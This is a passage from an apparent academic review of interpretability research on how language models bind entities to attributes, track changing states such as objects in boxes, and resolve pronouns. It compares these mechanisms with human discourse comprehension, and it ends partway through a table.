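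People choose the subject more often when they interpret a pronoun than when they decide whom to mention next. Most combinations of model and question did not show this difference. Llama-3.3-70B with yes-or-no questions came closest to matching people. Its answers differed between the two tasks by 21 and 31 points, depending on the type of verb, compared with 17 and 35 for people. But the type of verb influenced the model much less than it influenced people. It shifted the model's choices by 19 points for the next mention and 9 for the pronoun, compared with 47 and 29 for people.

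When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the prompt, head 6 in layer 13 attended from "them" back to "Mary and her sister". This is the closest either circuit study comes to examining interpretation, but they didn't test whether this attention affected what the model wrote next. A test could continue the text with "them" or "her", ask the model who waved back, and check whether disabling the head changes the answer.

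## How language models link entities to their attributes

Most research on binding uses facts simpler than whether a pronoun refers to the technician, such as who lives where or which box holds the apple. Language models attach labels to words, and these labels are their closest equivalent to a situation model's entries for people and things.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a model texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand, so the model's activations must contain that link.

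Their explanation is that the model gives each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and adds a vector for it to both members of the pair:

$$\text{vector at a name} = f_E(\text{name}) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{vector at a country} = f_A(\text{country}) + b_A(k)$$

Here *f* depends only on the word, and *b* depends only on the label *k*, which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's.

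If this is right, it should be possible to move the labels and leave the words alone. Feng and Steinhardt took the activations at the second country in many texts and at the first country in many others, and computed the average difference. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two labels. They added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand":

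| Word | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |
| Thailand | 1 | 0 |

The model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In a Llama model with 30 billion parameters, it did so almost every time. The percentages show how often the model still gave the answer that fits the text:

| Labels swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
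| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The names' | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the original pairs, and the model's answers recovered accordingly. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

A label is more than a word's position in the text. Transformers also encode position, but when Feng and Steinhardt swapped this information between the two names, the answers hardly changed. The labels can also transfer between topics. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from a task about coloured shapes, and the model still got 71% right, compared with 88% for labels from the same task and about 30% with no labels.

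Points between or beyond the usual label vectors also work as labels, but the model mixes up people whose labels are too close together. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that models solve by a different mechanism. They held the rest of the text's activations fixed during their swaps, so the swaps show how a model stores a pairing but not how it works one out.

### How the model finds the match

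In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama-7B identifies the object in one of seven boxes. They found a group of 72 attention heads that, on its own, gave the right answer 66% of the time. The whole model did equally well, and guessing would be right 14% of the time.

Some of these heads pass on an object's position in the text, and other heads then fetch the object at that position. In a shortened example, a document is in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the text ends with "Box X contains the". The researchers replace the heads' output with their output from another text, which has a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and ends with the same prompt for Box C. The model then tends to answer "cross", the third object in its own text. If the heads carried the object itself, it would answer "computer".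 Versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic were better at the task (82%), mostly by using the same heads in the same way.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of retrieval more generally as a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket. One half of the ticket (the address) stays with the coat (the payload), and the owner keeps the other half (the pointer). In a transformer, the pointer forms an attention head's query and the address forms the key. When they match, the head brings the payload forward.

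In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B seems to answer with two lookbacks. It starts by giving each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind to appear.

| Layers | Position | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" | Second character, second object |
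| 33–38 | "coffee" | The same two IDs as an address, with "second drink" as the payload |
| By 34 | Last word of the prompt | The same two IDs as pointers, copied from the question |
| 34–52 | Last word of the prompt | "Second drink", which now serves as the pointer for another lookback |
| From 56 | Last word of the prompt | "Coffee" |

The best evidence for these steps is an experiment in which the model gave an answer that was wrong for both stories. The researchers took the vector at the last word of a story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea, and inserted it into the original story. When they inserted it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the word. When they inserted it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because the vector represented only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer.

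The model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, unless the text says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Prakash and colleagues swapped activations between stories where he can and stories where he can't. Swaps at the sentence about observing changed the answer up to layer 23, and swaps at the question changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they swapped both. This fits a third lookback, with its address in the sentence about observing and its pointer in the question, since replacing only one of them would leave a pair that doesn't match. The payload may be Carla's ordering ID, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

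The model seems to label the parts of the story in advance and work out what Bob knows once there is a question about him, rather than build a list of his beliefs as it reads. This is closer to query-time retrieval than to incremental tracking. Each of these tests used 80 stories, all with questions the model had answered correctly.

### When there are many people

Labels for "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart, but labels for "eleventh" and "twelfth" are harder to distinguish. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested what happens with up to 20 pairs or triples. They distinguish three ways a model could find the answer, and designed texts in which each leads to a different one. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers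 copied the last word's vector from the second text into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

| Mechanism | What the moved vector would mean | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Look in the second group | jam |
| Lexical | Find what goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Find "pie" | pie |
| No effect | | tea |

With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers. Many other answers came from groups near the right position, which suggests that the model tracked position only roughly.

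In the middle groups, the other two mechanisms help, and which one dominates depends on word order. The answer to "What does Tim love?" comes after "Tim", so the vector at "tea" can include a copy of "Tim" for the lexical mechanism to match. The answer to "Who loves tea?" comes before "tea", and in a causal model the vector at "Tim" can't include anything from a later word, so the model mainly uses the reflexive mechanism, which gets a pointer to the answer and then follows it.

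A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the word "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap with "cod", an answer that didn't occur in the original text. If the vector had already contained the word, the model should have output "cod", but it didn't. The same swap one layer later did make it output "cod".

They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

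$$\text{score}(i) = w_P\,N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

Here *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. *N* is a bell curve around the positional group, wider for groups in the middle. The other two mechanisms each add weight to a single group, and the amount depends on the group's position. The formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 (out of 1) to the model's. A formula that always picks the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for one that treats all groups as equally likely.

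Position still matters. The bell curve alone reached 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for, while the lexical and reflexive terms together reached about 0.67. The same mixture appeared in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

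### A grid of people and relations

One label per pair isn't enough when a text gives several facts about the same person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a code with two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. In one of their texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin:

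| | Relation 1 (birthplace) | Relation 2 (home) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2 (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers fitted a regression that predicts both indices from the vector at each city in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. When they plotted the vectors along the two most useful directions, the cities formed a grid much like the table.

To test whether the model uses the grid, they asked it analogy questions, such as what goes with Jose if Sean goes with Phoenix. The model has to take the relation from "Phoenix" and the entity from "Jose", then find the city in that cell, which is Austin. Shifting the relation index at "Phoenix" from 1 to 2 lowered the model's score for Austin and raised its score for Berlin, the answer for relation 2. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions made the model much less accurate, while equal disturbances in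 random directions had little effect.

The relation index follows the order in which the text introduces the relations. If a later sentence gives a person's home before their birthplace, the grid stays largely the same. Meaning also matters, because relations such as "works as" and "serves as" get similar codes. Dai and colleagues used generated texts, some of which a language model had rewritten to sound more natural. They leave open what determines which entities get an index.

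### Real, painted and believed

A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting, so a record of the cup has to specify where each colour applies. Formal theories of meaning usually treat paintings, beliefs, memories and hypotheticals separately, because different inferences hold in each. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead treated them all as "mental spaces" that speakers set up in the same way. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked which view fits language models better.

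Researchers gave language models texts in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, ending with "Consider the cup." At the last word, probes could read both colours from the activations, with 96% accuracy for the real one and 94% for the painted one. The researchers then used distributed alignment search to find a part of the activations that controls which of the two colours the model gives. They found this part using one kind of alternative to reality, such as hypotheticals, and tested it unchanged on the other kinds. Intervening on it changed 79 to 92% of the answers in three models with about three billion parameters each, compared with 28 to 38% for a random part of the same size. The part found using paintings transferred least well to the other kinds. Results for beliefs didn't stand out, although formal theories treat beliefs as a special case.

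This favours Fauconnier's view, at least for how models store such facts. But it doesn't test what makes beliefs special in formal theories, which is that someone can believe something about Clark Kent without believing it about Superman.

In a companion study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked more closely at texts in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. They found that the model stores the colour separately from the choice between belief and reality. At the colour word, a part of the activations trained to change answers about Anna's belief changed answers about reality almost as well. They call this part the value slot. At the end of the question, another part, the router, determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with reality. When Steele and colleagues used the router's activation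 from a text about a different object in a different colour, the model's answer switched from the true colour to the one Anna believes the cup is, and never to the colour in the other text. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy about beliefs from 96% to zero.

A probe at the colour word could still distinguish belief from reality perfectly. But that information isn't in the part that controls the colour, so a researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

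The models handled most of the more complicated spaces that Steele and colleagues tried, such as what Alice used to believe, but failed on "might believe". When told that somebody might believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, and then asked about the possible belief, the models gave the wrong answer, "red", a probability of 40 to 96%.

Two other results are evidence against a single record of the cup. When a text described both a cup and a bowl, the vector at "cup" contained the bowl's colours almost as clearly as the cup's, and the small difference vanished after about 16 filler sentences. The model seems to retrieve the colour from the earlier text when a question requires it. In another task, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a swap that always changed the colour the model reported never changed the person it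 chose. If one record supplied both answers, they should have changed together. In Falcon3-3B, the same kind of swap changed the person about half the time.

Most of these experiments use short template sentences about colours. The results come from different models, because each test needs a model that can do the task. Simpler swaps that didn't use a learned part of the activations worked no better than random swaps. The findings therefore depend on a method that can sometimes find structure a model doesn't use.

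### How close this comes to a discourse referent

A binding ID is independent of the name it labels, like the *x* in a discourse representation, and the grid lets several facts share one entity index. A model can also use such an index without a name. Dai and colleagues tried texts that say a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, then describe "the person living in Canada" as female. From the vector at "female", they could identify the right person about 95% of the time, even when this went against a stereotype. Interpreting a pronoun requires much the same step. In their printed example, however, the descriptions come in the same order as the people, so a model could also get the index by counting.

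An index by order of mention leaves out a good deal of what a discourse referent does:

- **Identity.** If a text mentions Peter and later "the student", an index by mention could give him two labels. A discourse representation would add that they are the same person.
- **Existence.** The donkey that Pedro doesn't own is the second thing mentioned, but "it" can't refer to it afterwards. A label for "second" doesn't express this, although something like the router might.
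- **Unmentioned things.** Gernsbacher's plates and the train made of an engine and a boxcar have no words of their own for a label to attach to.

The facts also stay at the words that stated them, whereas a discourse representation gathers them in one place. This difference matters most when the facts change. For example, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) finds that after two boxes swap contents, models mainly remap the labels when they reach the question.

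For the sentence about Paul and George, the labels could supply the candidates for "he" but, like discourse referents, would not determine which man it refers to. They could help test which man the model picks. Suppose the sentence is extended to "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available, because he was in Berlin." If the vector at "Berlin" has George's entity index, the model has attached the new fact to the right man before anyone asks about it. Dai and colleagues' texts already include facts that follow "he", but in those texts "he" always refers to the man just named.

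## Boxes and objects: what language models do when the situation changes

A label can link an apple to the box it is in, but if somebody moves the apple, the old link stays in the text. A causal language model can either record the new location as it reads (incremental tracking) or combine the original location with the move when it is asked where the apple is (query-time retrieval).

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the task behind most of the evidence on this. A text lists the contents of seven boxes. Up to 12 operations then put objects into boxes, remove them or move them from one box to another, and the model has to complete a sentence about one of the boxes. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the text ends with "Box 1 contains the":

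| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| "Put the watch into Box 1." | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| "Remove the jar from Box 2." | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1." | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The full answer is the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order. The other four boxes hold one object each and nothing happens to them, so a model could answer a question about one of them by copying the opening description. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box in question. They also drew the objects at random from 100 nouns, so knowing where such things are usually kept doesn't help. They left out any operation that empties a whole box, because a model could ignore everything before such an operation.

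The basic version still allows a shortcut. Every operation names the object, so the last sentence that mentions an object gives its location. A model can list what is in Box 1 by collecting the objects whose last mention puts them there, without working out what the boxes held at each step in between.

### Seven beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had earlier reported in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* that two models, BART and T5, represent situations as they change. In one test, the text describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then says how people pour, drain and mix the contents. A linear probe identified the final contents of about 75% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed.

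Kim and Schuster reanalyzed these results, separating easy cases from hard ones. In 62.7% of cases the beaker ended as it began, and in another 24.9% it started with liquid and ended up empty, which a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" can reveal. On these easy cases the probe was right 86.8% of the time. On the other 12.4%, where the model had to combine the starting contents with later changes, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

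The design also couldn't have shown incremental tracking. The part of BART and T5 that processes the input uses context from both directions, as a masked model does. The probe used the vectors at each beaker's opening description, which could already contain information from every later instruction.

The beaker study did include an intervention, using one text that drained the first beaker and another that drained the second. The researchers replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the second text, which should make the model act as if both beakers were empty. After the swap, 75% of the instructions T5 generated were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 38% before. So these vectors affect what the model writes next. But an emptied beaker is one of the easy cases, and the experiment doesn't show that the model can combine several changes.

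Most models of 2023 did badly on the box task. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 did better: even after seven operations on the same box, it named the exact contents in over a quarter of cases. It had been trained on large amounts of computer code, in which variables often change value. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models.

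### One box or all of them

Tang and colleagues looked inside models that can do some of this, mainly CodeLlama-13B, and repeated the central tests on Llama-3.1-70B. They trained probes on the vector at the last word of the text, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

A global probe has to say which box an object is in, if any. If the model keeps a running record of the whole situation and this record reaches the last word, the probe should be able to locate the clock and the television as easily as the peach. A local probe only has to say whether an object is in the box that the question names. These are the results for CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects that the text mentions:

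| Probe | What it has to decide | Best accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box is the object in? | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Local | Is the object in the queried box? | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

The global probe's task was harder, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable. The local accuracy is also inflated, because most objects aren't in the queried box and the probe is scored as correct for leaving them out. The local probe identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects it placed there belonged. Even so, the model's representation of the last word carries a fair amount of information about the queried box and little about where everything else is. A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the model does represent the objects, but not sorted by box.

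The model might instead have stored each box's new contents at the operation that changed it. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the vector at the final "1" could record the peach, the watch and the apple. Tang and colleagues trained probes there too:

| Where the probe reads | Objects in the box that it finds | Objects it names that are in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation, CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 13% |
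| Box number in an operation, Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 15% |
| Box number in the question, CodeLlama-13B | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the question, CodeLlama-13B | 63% | 57% |

The contents are therefore hard to read even right after the question names the box, but much easier to read two words later, where the model has to produce them.

If the model instead tracked the box's contents from layer to layer at the last word, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues tested only texts that the model had answered correctly and found no such order in either model. Probes could read the earlier contents at roughly the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately, as expected if the probes were picking up the objects common to both. The model seems to gather the relevant objects from across the text in parallel.

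CodeLlama-13B's mistakes support the same conclusion. When a box held some objects from the opening description and others added by a "put" operation, the model usually listed only one set and rarely both. A single record of the box's contents should have supplied both. The model retrieves the two sets using partly different attention heads. The early heads that link an object to its box hardly overlap for the two sets, but the heads that fetch the object at the end are largely the same.

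These mistakes are common enough to be another reason for caution. After one operation on the queried box, CodeLlama-13B gave the complete right answer only 13% of the time, even excluding empty boxes, which it handles badly. Llama-3.1-70B did so 29% of the time with empty boxes included, or 91% when the prompt began with two worked examples. The probing experiments used no worked examples, and Tang and colleagues report signs that examples change the method CodeLlama-13B uses. So the larger model may also work differently when it has the examples that improve its answers.

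### The remove tag

Removing an object poses a special problem for query-time retrieval because the sentence about putting the jar in Box 2 is still in the text, and the model has to avoid retrieving it.

Tang and colleagues first compared texts with and without a "remove" sentence. Adding the sentence raised the model's scores for most objects in the text, presumably because it made clear that the answer should be an object. The removed object's score rose least, so the object fell in the ranking. But it also fell in the ranking, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question.

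To find a signal that marks an object as removed, they then trained probes to tell whether each pairing of an object and a box was absent, present or removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2". To see which signal the model uses, the researchers erased the part of the vector that the probe was reading. Erasing it at "jar", in an early layer, made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at "2" had no effect.

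At the word "jar", however, the model hasn't yet reached the box number, so the signal there can only mean "the jar is gone", not "the jar is gone from Box 2". Tang and colleagues call this signal a remove tag and conclude that it suppresses the object in every box. This never causes an error in the original task, because each object exists only once and a jar removed from one box can't be in another. The box-specific signal at "2" would be more reliable, but it weakens as the text gets longer, and the model doesn't seem to rely on it.

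If this is right, the model should fail when an object is removed from one place but present in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations:

| Situation | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | the hat |
| Two objects of the same kind | There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | the jar and the pill |
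| An object that comes back | The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Somebody removes the peach and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | the apple and the peach |

They counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. In those cases, they erased the remove tag at the object's name and checked whether the model then included the object. The repair rates are for whichever single layer worked best.

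| Situation | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects of the same kind | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| An object that comes back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two pills are the best test because they leave the reader nothing to correct. In the first situation, somebody asks for a hat to be removed from a box that has no hat in it, and a cooperative reader might assume that they got the number wrong and meant Box 3. In the second, a reader with a separate entry for each pill would remove one and keep the other, as discourse representation theory requires. The smaller model lost the second pill more than half the time, and erasing the tag usually brought it back, so the tag was probably the cause.

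The peach fits less well. In the 13B model, erasing the tag rarely helped, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to work out which of the two operations came last. This model often leaves out objects in any case, so some of the missing peaches may have nothing to do with removal. The 70B model got nearly all of these texts right. It must have some way of letting a later "put" override an earlier "remove", which the tag alone doesn't provide. (Its 50% repair rate is based on about three failures.)

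### Swapping two boxes

Every operation in these tests names its object, but Oh and Demberg used one that doesn't. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence is "Swap the items of Box S and Box R", and the question is which item Box R contains. The shortcut fails here because the last mention of the sock puts it in Box S, but after the swap it is in Box R.

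They compare two hypotheses. Under a global state update, the model works out the whole new arrangement at the swap and later reads the answer from it. Under what they call retrieval-conditioned rebinding, the model keeps the original pairs, remembers that two boxes have been swapped, and applies the swap when it needs an answer. Suppose R and the rabbit have label 0, S and the sock label 1, and T and the toy label 2. A swap of the boxes with labels *i* and *j* changes the label that the model looks for:

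$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(k) = k \text{ for every other label } k$$

For Box R, the swap turns label 0 into 1, and the object with label 1 is the sock. For Box T, the label stays 2, and the model finds the toy.

Oh and Demberg used interchange interventions to trace where Gemma-2-9B's answer comes from. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question, while information about the sock went directly from its mention in the opening description to the answer, in the later layers. They take this as evidence against a global update, in which information about the sock should pass through an updated representation of Box R.

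That inference is weaker than it looks, because a running record doesn't have to contain the objects themselves. At the swap, the model could store "Box R now goes with label 1", and only at the end retrieve the word "sock" from the opening description. The model would then be tracking the change incrementally, even though "sock" still came directly from the opening description.

A further experiment addresses this better. The researchers replaced the vector at the full stop after the swap with one from a text with a different arrangement, then asked about each of the three boxes. If the full stop held the whole new arrangement, in terms of either labels or objects, all three answers should have changed, but the replacement mainly affected the answer about one box. Replacing the vector at the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect, and on all three boxes, but both hypotheses predict that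 because the colon comes after the question. The limited effect at the full stop suggests that the model has encoded something about the swap by then, but not the complete arrangement, or at least not at that position.

### The circuit for a swap

Path patching gave Oh and Demberg a chain of attention heads in five groups, which they letter backwards from the answer:

| Group | Proposed role |
|---|---|
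| E, binding anchor | Writes the box's label at its place in the opening description |
| D, swap position transmitter | Passes this information along through the swap sentence |
| C, position updater | Uses it to attend to the box whose contents are now relevant |
| B, dereferencer | Reads the updated label and works out where to look |
| A, answer retriever | Attends to the object there and raises its score |

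In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough to get 89% of new questions right, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads got 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. None of the 38 belongs to group E. Oh and Demberg suggest that the labels are already in the residual stream by the time the other groups use them.

The number of steps in the chain shouldn't be taken too literally, since the search ran for five rounds, modeled on an earlier circuit for boxes that don't change. Group B's role has more direct support. The researchers took a second text that introduces the boxes in a different order, so that the answer is in a different position, and copied only group B's attention pattern from it into the original run. This strongly raised the score of "rabbit", the object at that position in the original text. In a control, the second text kept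 the original order but had an egg instead of the sock, and copying the pattern hardly raised the score of "egg". So these heads determine which position the model attends to, and don't carry the object itself.

Similar circuits turned up in three other models:

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
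| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

In Gemma-2-9B, changing the label in the heads' queries redirected their attention, and changing the keys to match mostly cancelled the effect, as it should if the model compares the two. But in the Llama models, the label information is mainly in the keys, and the effects of changing both didn't cancel out.

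Most of these texts have a single swap, which takes little computation to apply at the last moment. A second swap takes more. Suppose R and S swap first, and then S and T. To find what is in Box T, the model has to undo the swaps in reverse order. The second swap leads from label 2 to label 1, and the first leads from 1 to 0, so Box T contains the rabbit. With many swaps, a model that waits for the question would have to undo them all in its remaining layers, whereas one that combined swaps as it read would have less left to do. Oh and Demberg got consistent results with more boxes and an extra swap added as a distractor, but they leave multiple swaps to future work.

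### Recovering the state after every sentence

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict both box studies. Liu used stories from a collection called bAbI, in which people walk between rooms and pick up or put down objects. Liu saved a model's vector at the end of each sentence and reconstructed where every object was at that point. The reconstruction was 98.1% accurate for Qwen2.5-7B, and 97.3% when it used only the story so far. This would suggest that the model tracks the location of every object as it reads.

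These stories are harder than the box lists in one way. When Mary picks up the milk and goes to the garden, the milk goes too, although the sentence about the garden doesn't mention it. Liu's method handles this by first predicting where each person is and who holds what, and then applying a fixed rule:

$$\text{place}_t(\text{object}) = \begin{cases} \text{place}_t(\text{holder}) & \text{if somebody holds it} \\ \text{place}_{t-1}(\text{object}) & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

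The method predicts the people and the holders with a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores whole sequences of states. The vector for the current sentence determines how likely each change is, and whatever doesn't change carries over from the sentence before. Tang and colleagues' probes, in contrast, treat each position separately.

| What the decoder uses | Objects placed correctly |
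|---|---|
| Each sentence's vector separately, with a linear probe for the object's place | 42.0% |
| Each sentence's vector separately, for people and holders, then the rule | 46.2% |
| The same, with states carried over between sentences | 98.1% |
| The same, but with only the current sentence's word embeddings instead of the model's vectors | 98.5% |

The last row shows that the decoder can track the objects itself. It placed them as well with word embeddings as with the language model's own vectors, even though word embeddings carry nothing over from earlier sentences. Those for "Mary went to the garden", for example, contain nothing about the milk. The decoder only needs information from each sentence about who moved or picked something up. Liu draws the same conclusion and says that high accuracy doesn't prove that the language model maintains these states.

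So the study doesn't conflict with the box studies. It measures whether each sentence's vector identifies the event in that sentence, which nobody doubts. The figures comparable to the box studies are those for separate sentences, which are much lower, as expected if no single vector holds a full record. But they only weakly support query-time retrieval, because Liu doesn't report how well word embeddings do without the carried-over states, and without that result we can't judge how much of the 42% comes from the language model.

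### A record in many places

The main objection to Tang and colleagues is that their probes could have missed a record spread over several positions. Liu's control also shows why this objection is hard to answer. A probe that reads many positions could find such a record, but it could also assemble one from separate events, as Liu's decoder does, so it could succeed even if the model had no such record.

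The objection also has a problem of definition. If the model stores the latest information about Box 1 at one word and about the peach at another, and combines them only when asked, it is doing query-time retrieval. A scattered record would count as incremental tracking only if its pieces took earlier events into account, for example if the vector at "Put the watch into Box 1" also represented the peach. Tang and colleagues probed the operations for this and found little, though a linear probe could have missed information in another form. They also tested whether remove tags build up, so that a later operation would also represent earlier removals, but probes for this performed near chance.

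Query-time retrieval is the better-supported account for the texts these studies used. The evidence is strongest for removal, where the proposed mechanism predicted new errors and erasing the tag corrected many of them.

### Stories and larger models

People rarely read lists of boxes, and a model trained on stories might do better with stories. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short narratives about someone tidying a room, and compared the probabilities each model gave to a right and a wrong continuation. A model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people, who chose the right continuation 79% of the time. Models of around 70 billion parameters were close to perfect. Replacing the objects with nonsense words or with unlikely things such as a volcano changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on where such objects are usually kept.

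Success on these stories doesn't show incremental tracking either. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence to mention an object always names the place where it ends up, so the shortcut from the box task works here too. They say that their results can't be used to determine which method the models use, and ask whether the mechanisms that Tang and colleagues found also operate in more natural texts. The bAbI stories would be a better test of incremental tracking, because the milk changes place without being mentioned. After "Mary went to the garden", a language model that keeps its situation model up to date should represent the milk as being in the garden before anybody asks about it.

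The models in the box studies have between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and the best current ones are far more capable. Tang and colleagues' 70B model made fewer of the predicted errors than the 13B one in all three situations. Larger models could be using a better method, or only applying the same one more accurately, and behaviour alone can't show which. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) finds that even closed frontier models don't reliably solve long problems in which a variable's new value depends on its old one. Such tracking is therefore still difficult for them, but this result doesn't show whether they update anything while they read.

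Transformers can learn to track changes incrementally. Those trained on shuffled objects combined the events as they went along, but they had to give the full arrangement after every step. A model trained on ordinary text may gain little from keeping everything up to date if most questions in that text concern one thing at a time.

### Readers who look things up

Query-time retrieval would be a clear difference between language models and people only if people handled the same texts differently. Kim and Schuster doubt that anyone could remember the contents of seven boxes after one reading, but they had no trouble answering with the written description in front of them. They consider this the fairer comparison, since a transformer can attend to any earlier word. A person who answers by looking back at the page also retrieves the facts on demand.

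The experiments on shallow reading showed that even in easier texts, readers don't always work things out in advance. Yet John's sweatshirt became harder to recall once he had taken it off, even though nothing had prompted readers to keep track of it. Nothing in the box studies corresponds to that. The remove tag comes closest, because it also makes an object less available. But the sweatshirt became less available because it was no longer with John, whereas the tag affects a pill in Box 3 because somebody removed a different pill from Box 0.

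Neither box study includes a pronoun whose referent depends on the changes. A pronoun in the middle of a text acts as a query, so a model that retrieves the state only when queried could interpret the pronoun correctly without keeping a running record. It would need to retrieve the state as it was at that point in the story.

Kim and Schuster's harder versions of the task come close to testing this. One has a big brain and a small brain in different boxes, and an operation may be just "Move the brain from Box 1 to Box 2." To understand the sentence, the model needs to know which brain is in Box 1 at that moment, much as a reader may need to know the current situation to interpret "it". In 2023, GPT-3.5 could do some of these, but its accuracy fell quickly towards a random baseline as the number of operations grew. A smaller model, T5, made almost all its mistakes on such sentences even after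 training on the task. The 2026 studies traced only operations that name their objects outright or, for the swap, the two boxes, so they don't show how a model handles a sentence that it can't understand without knowing what has changed.

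## Language models on texts written to test human readers

If a language model interprets pronouns the way people do, it should have trouble with the same texts. Since 2020, researchers have given language models psychologists' materials and compared their word probabilities or answers with people's responses. A mismatch counts against any account that predicted a match, though a match alone doesn't show how a model works.

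### Who comes next

In *Predicting Reference*, Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020) tested whether language models share the verb biases that psychologists found in people. They gave GPT-2 and Transformer-XL sentences such as "John aggravated Mary" and "John praised Mary", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. People expect to hear more about John after "aggravated" and about Mary after "praised", especially if the sentence continues with "because". If it continues with "and as a result", they expect Mary after both verbs.

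| GPT-2's preference for the subject (John) | Verbs like "aggravated" | Verbs like "praised" |
|---|---|---|
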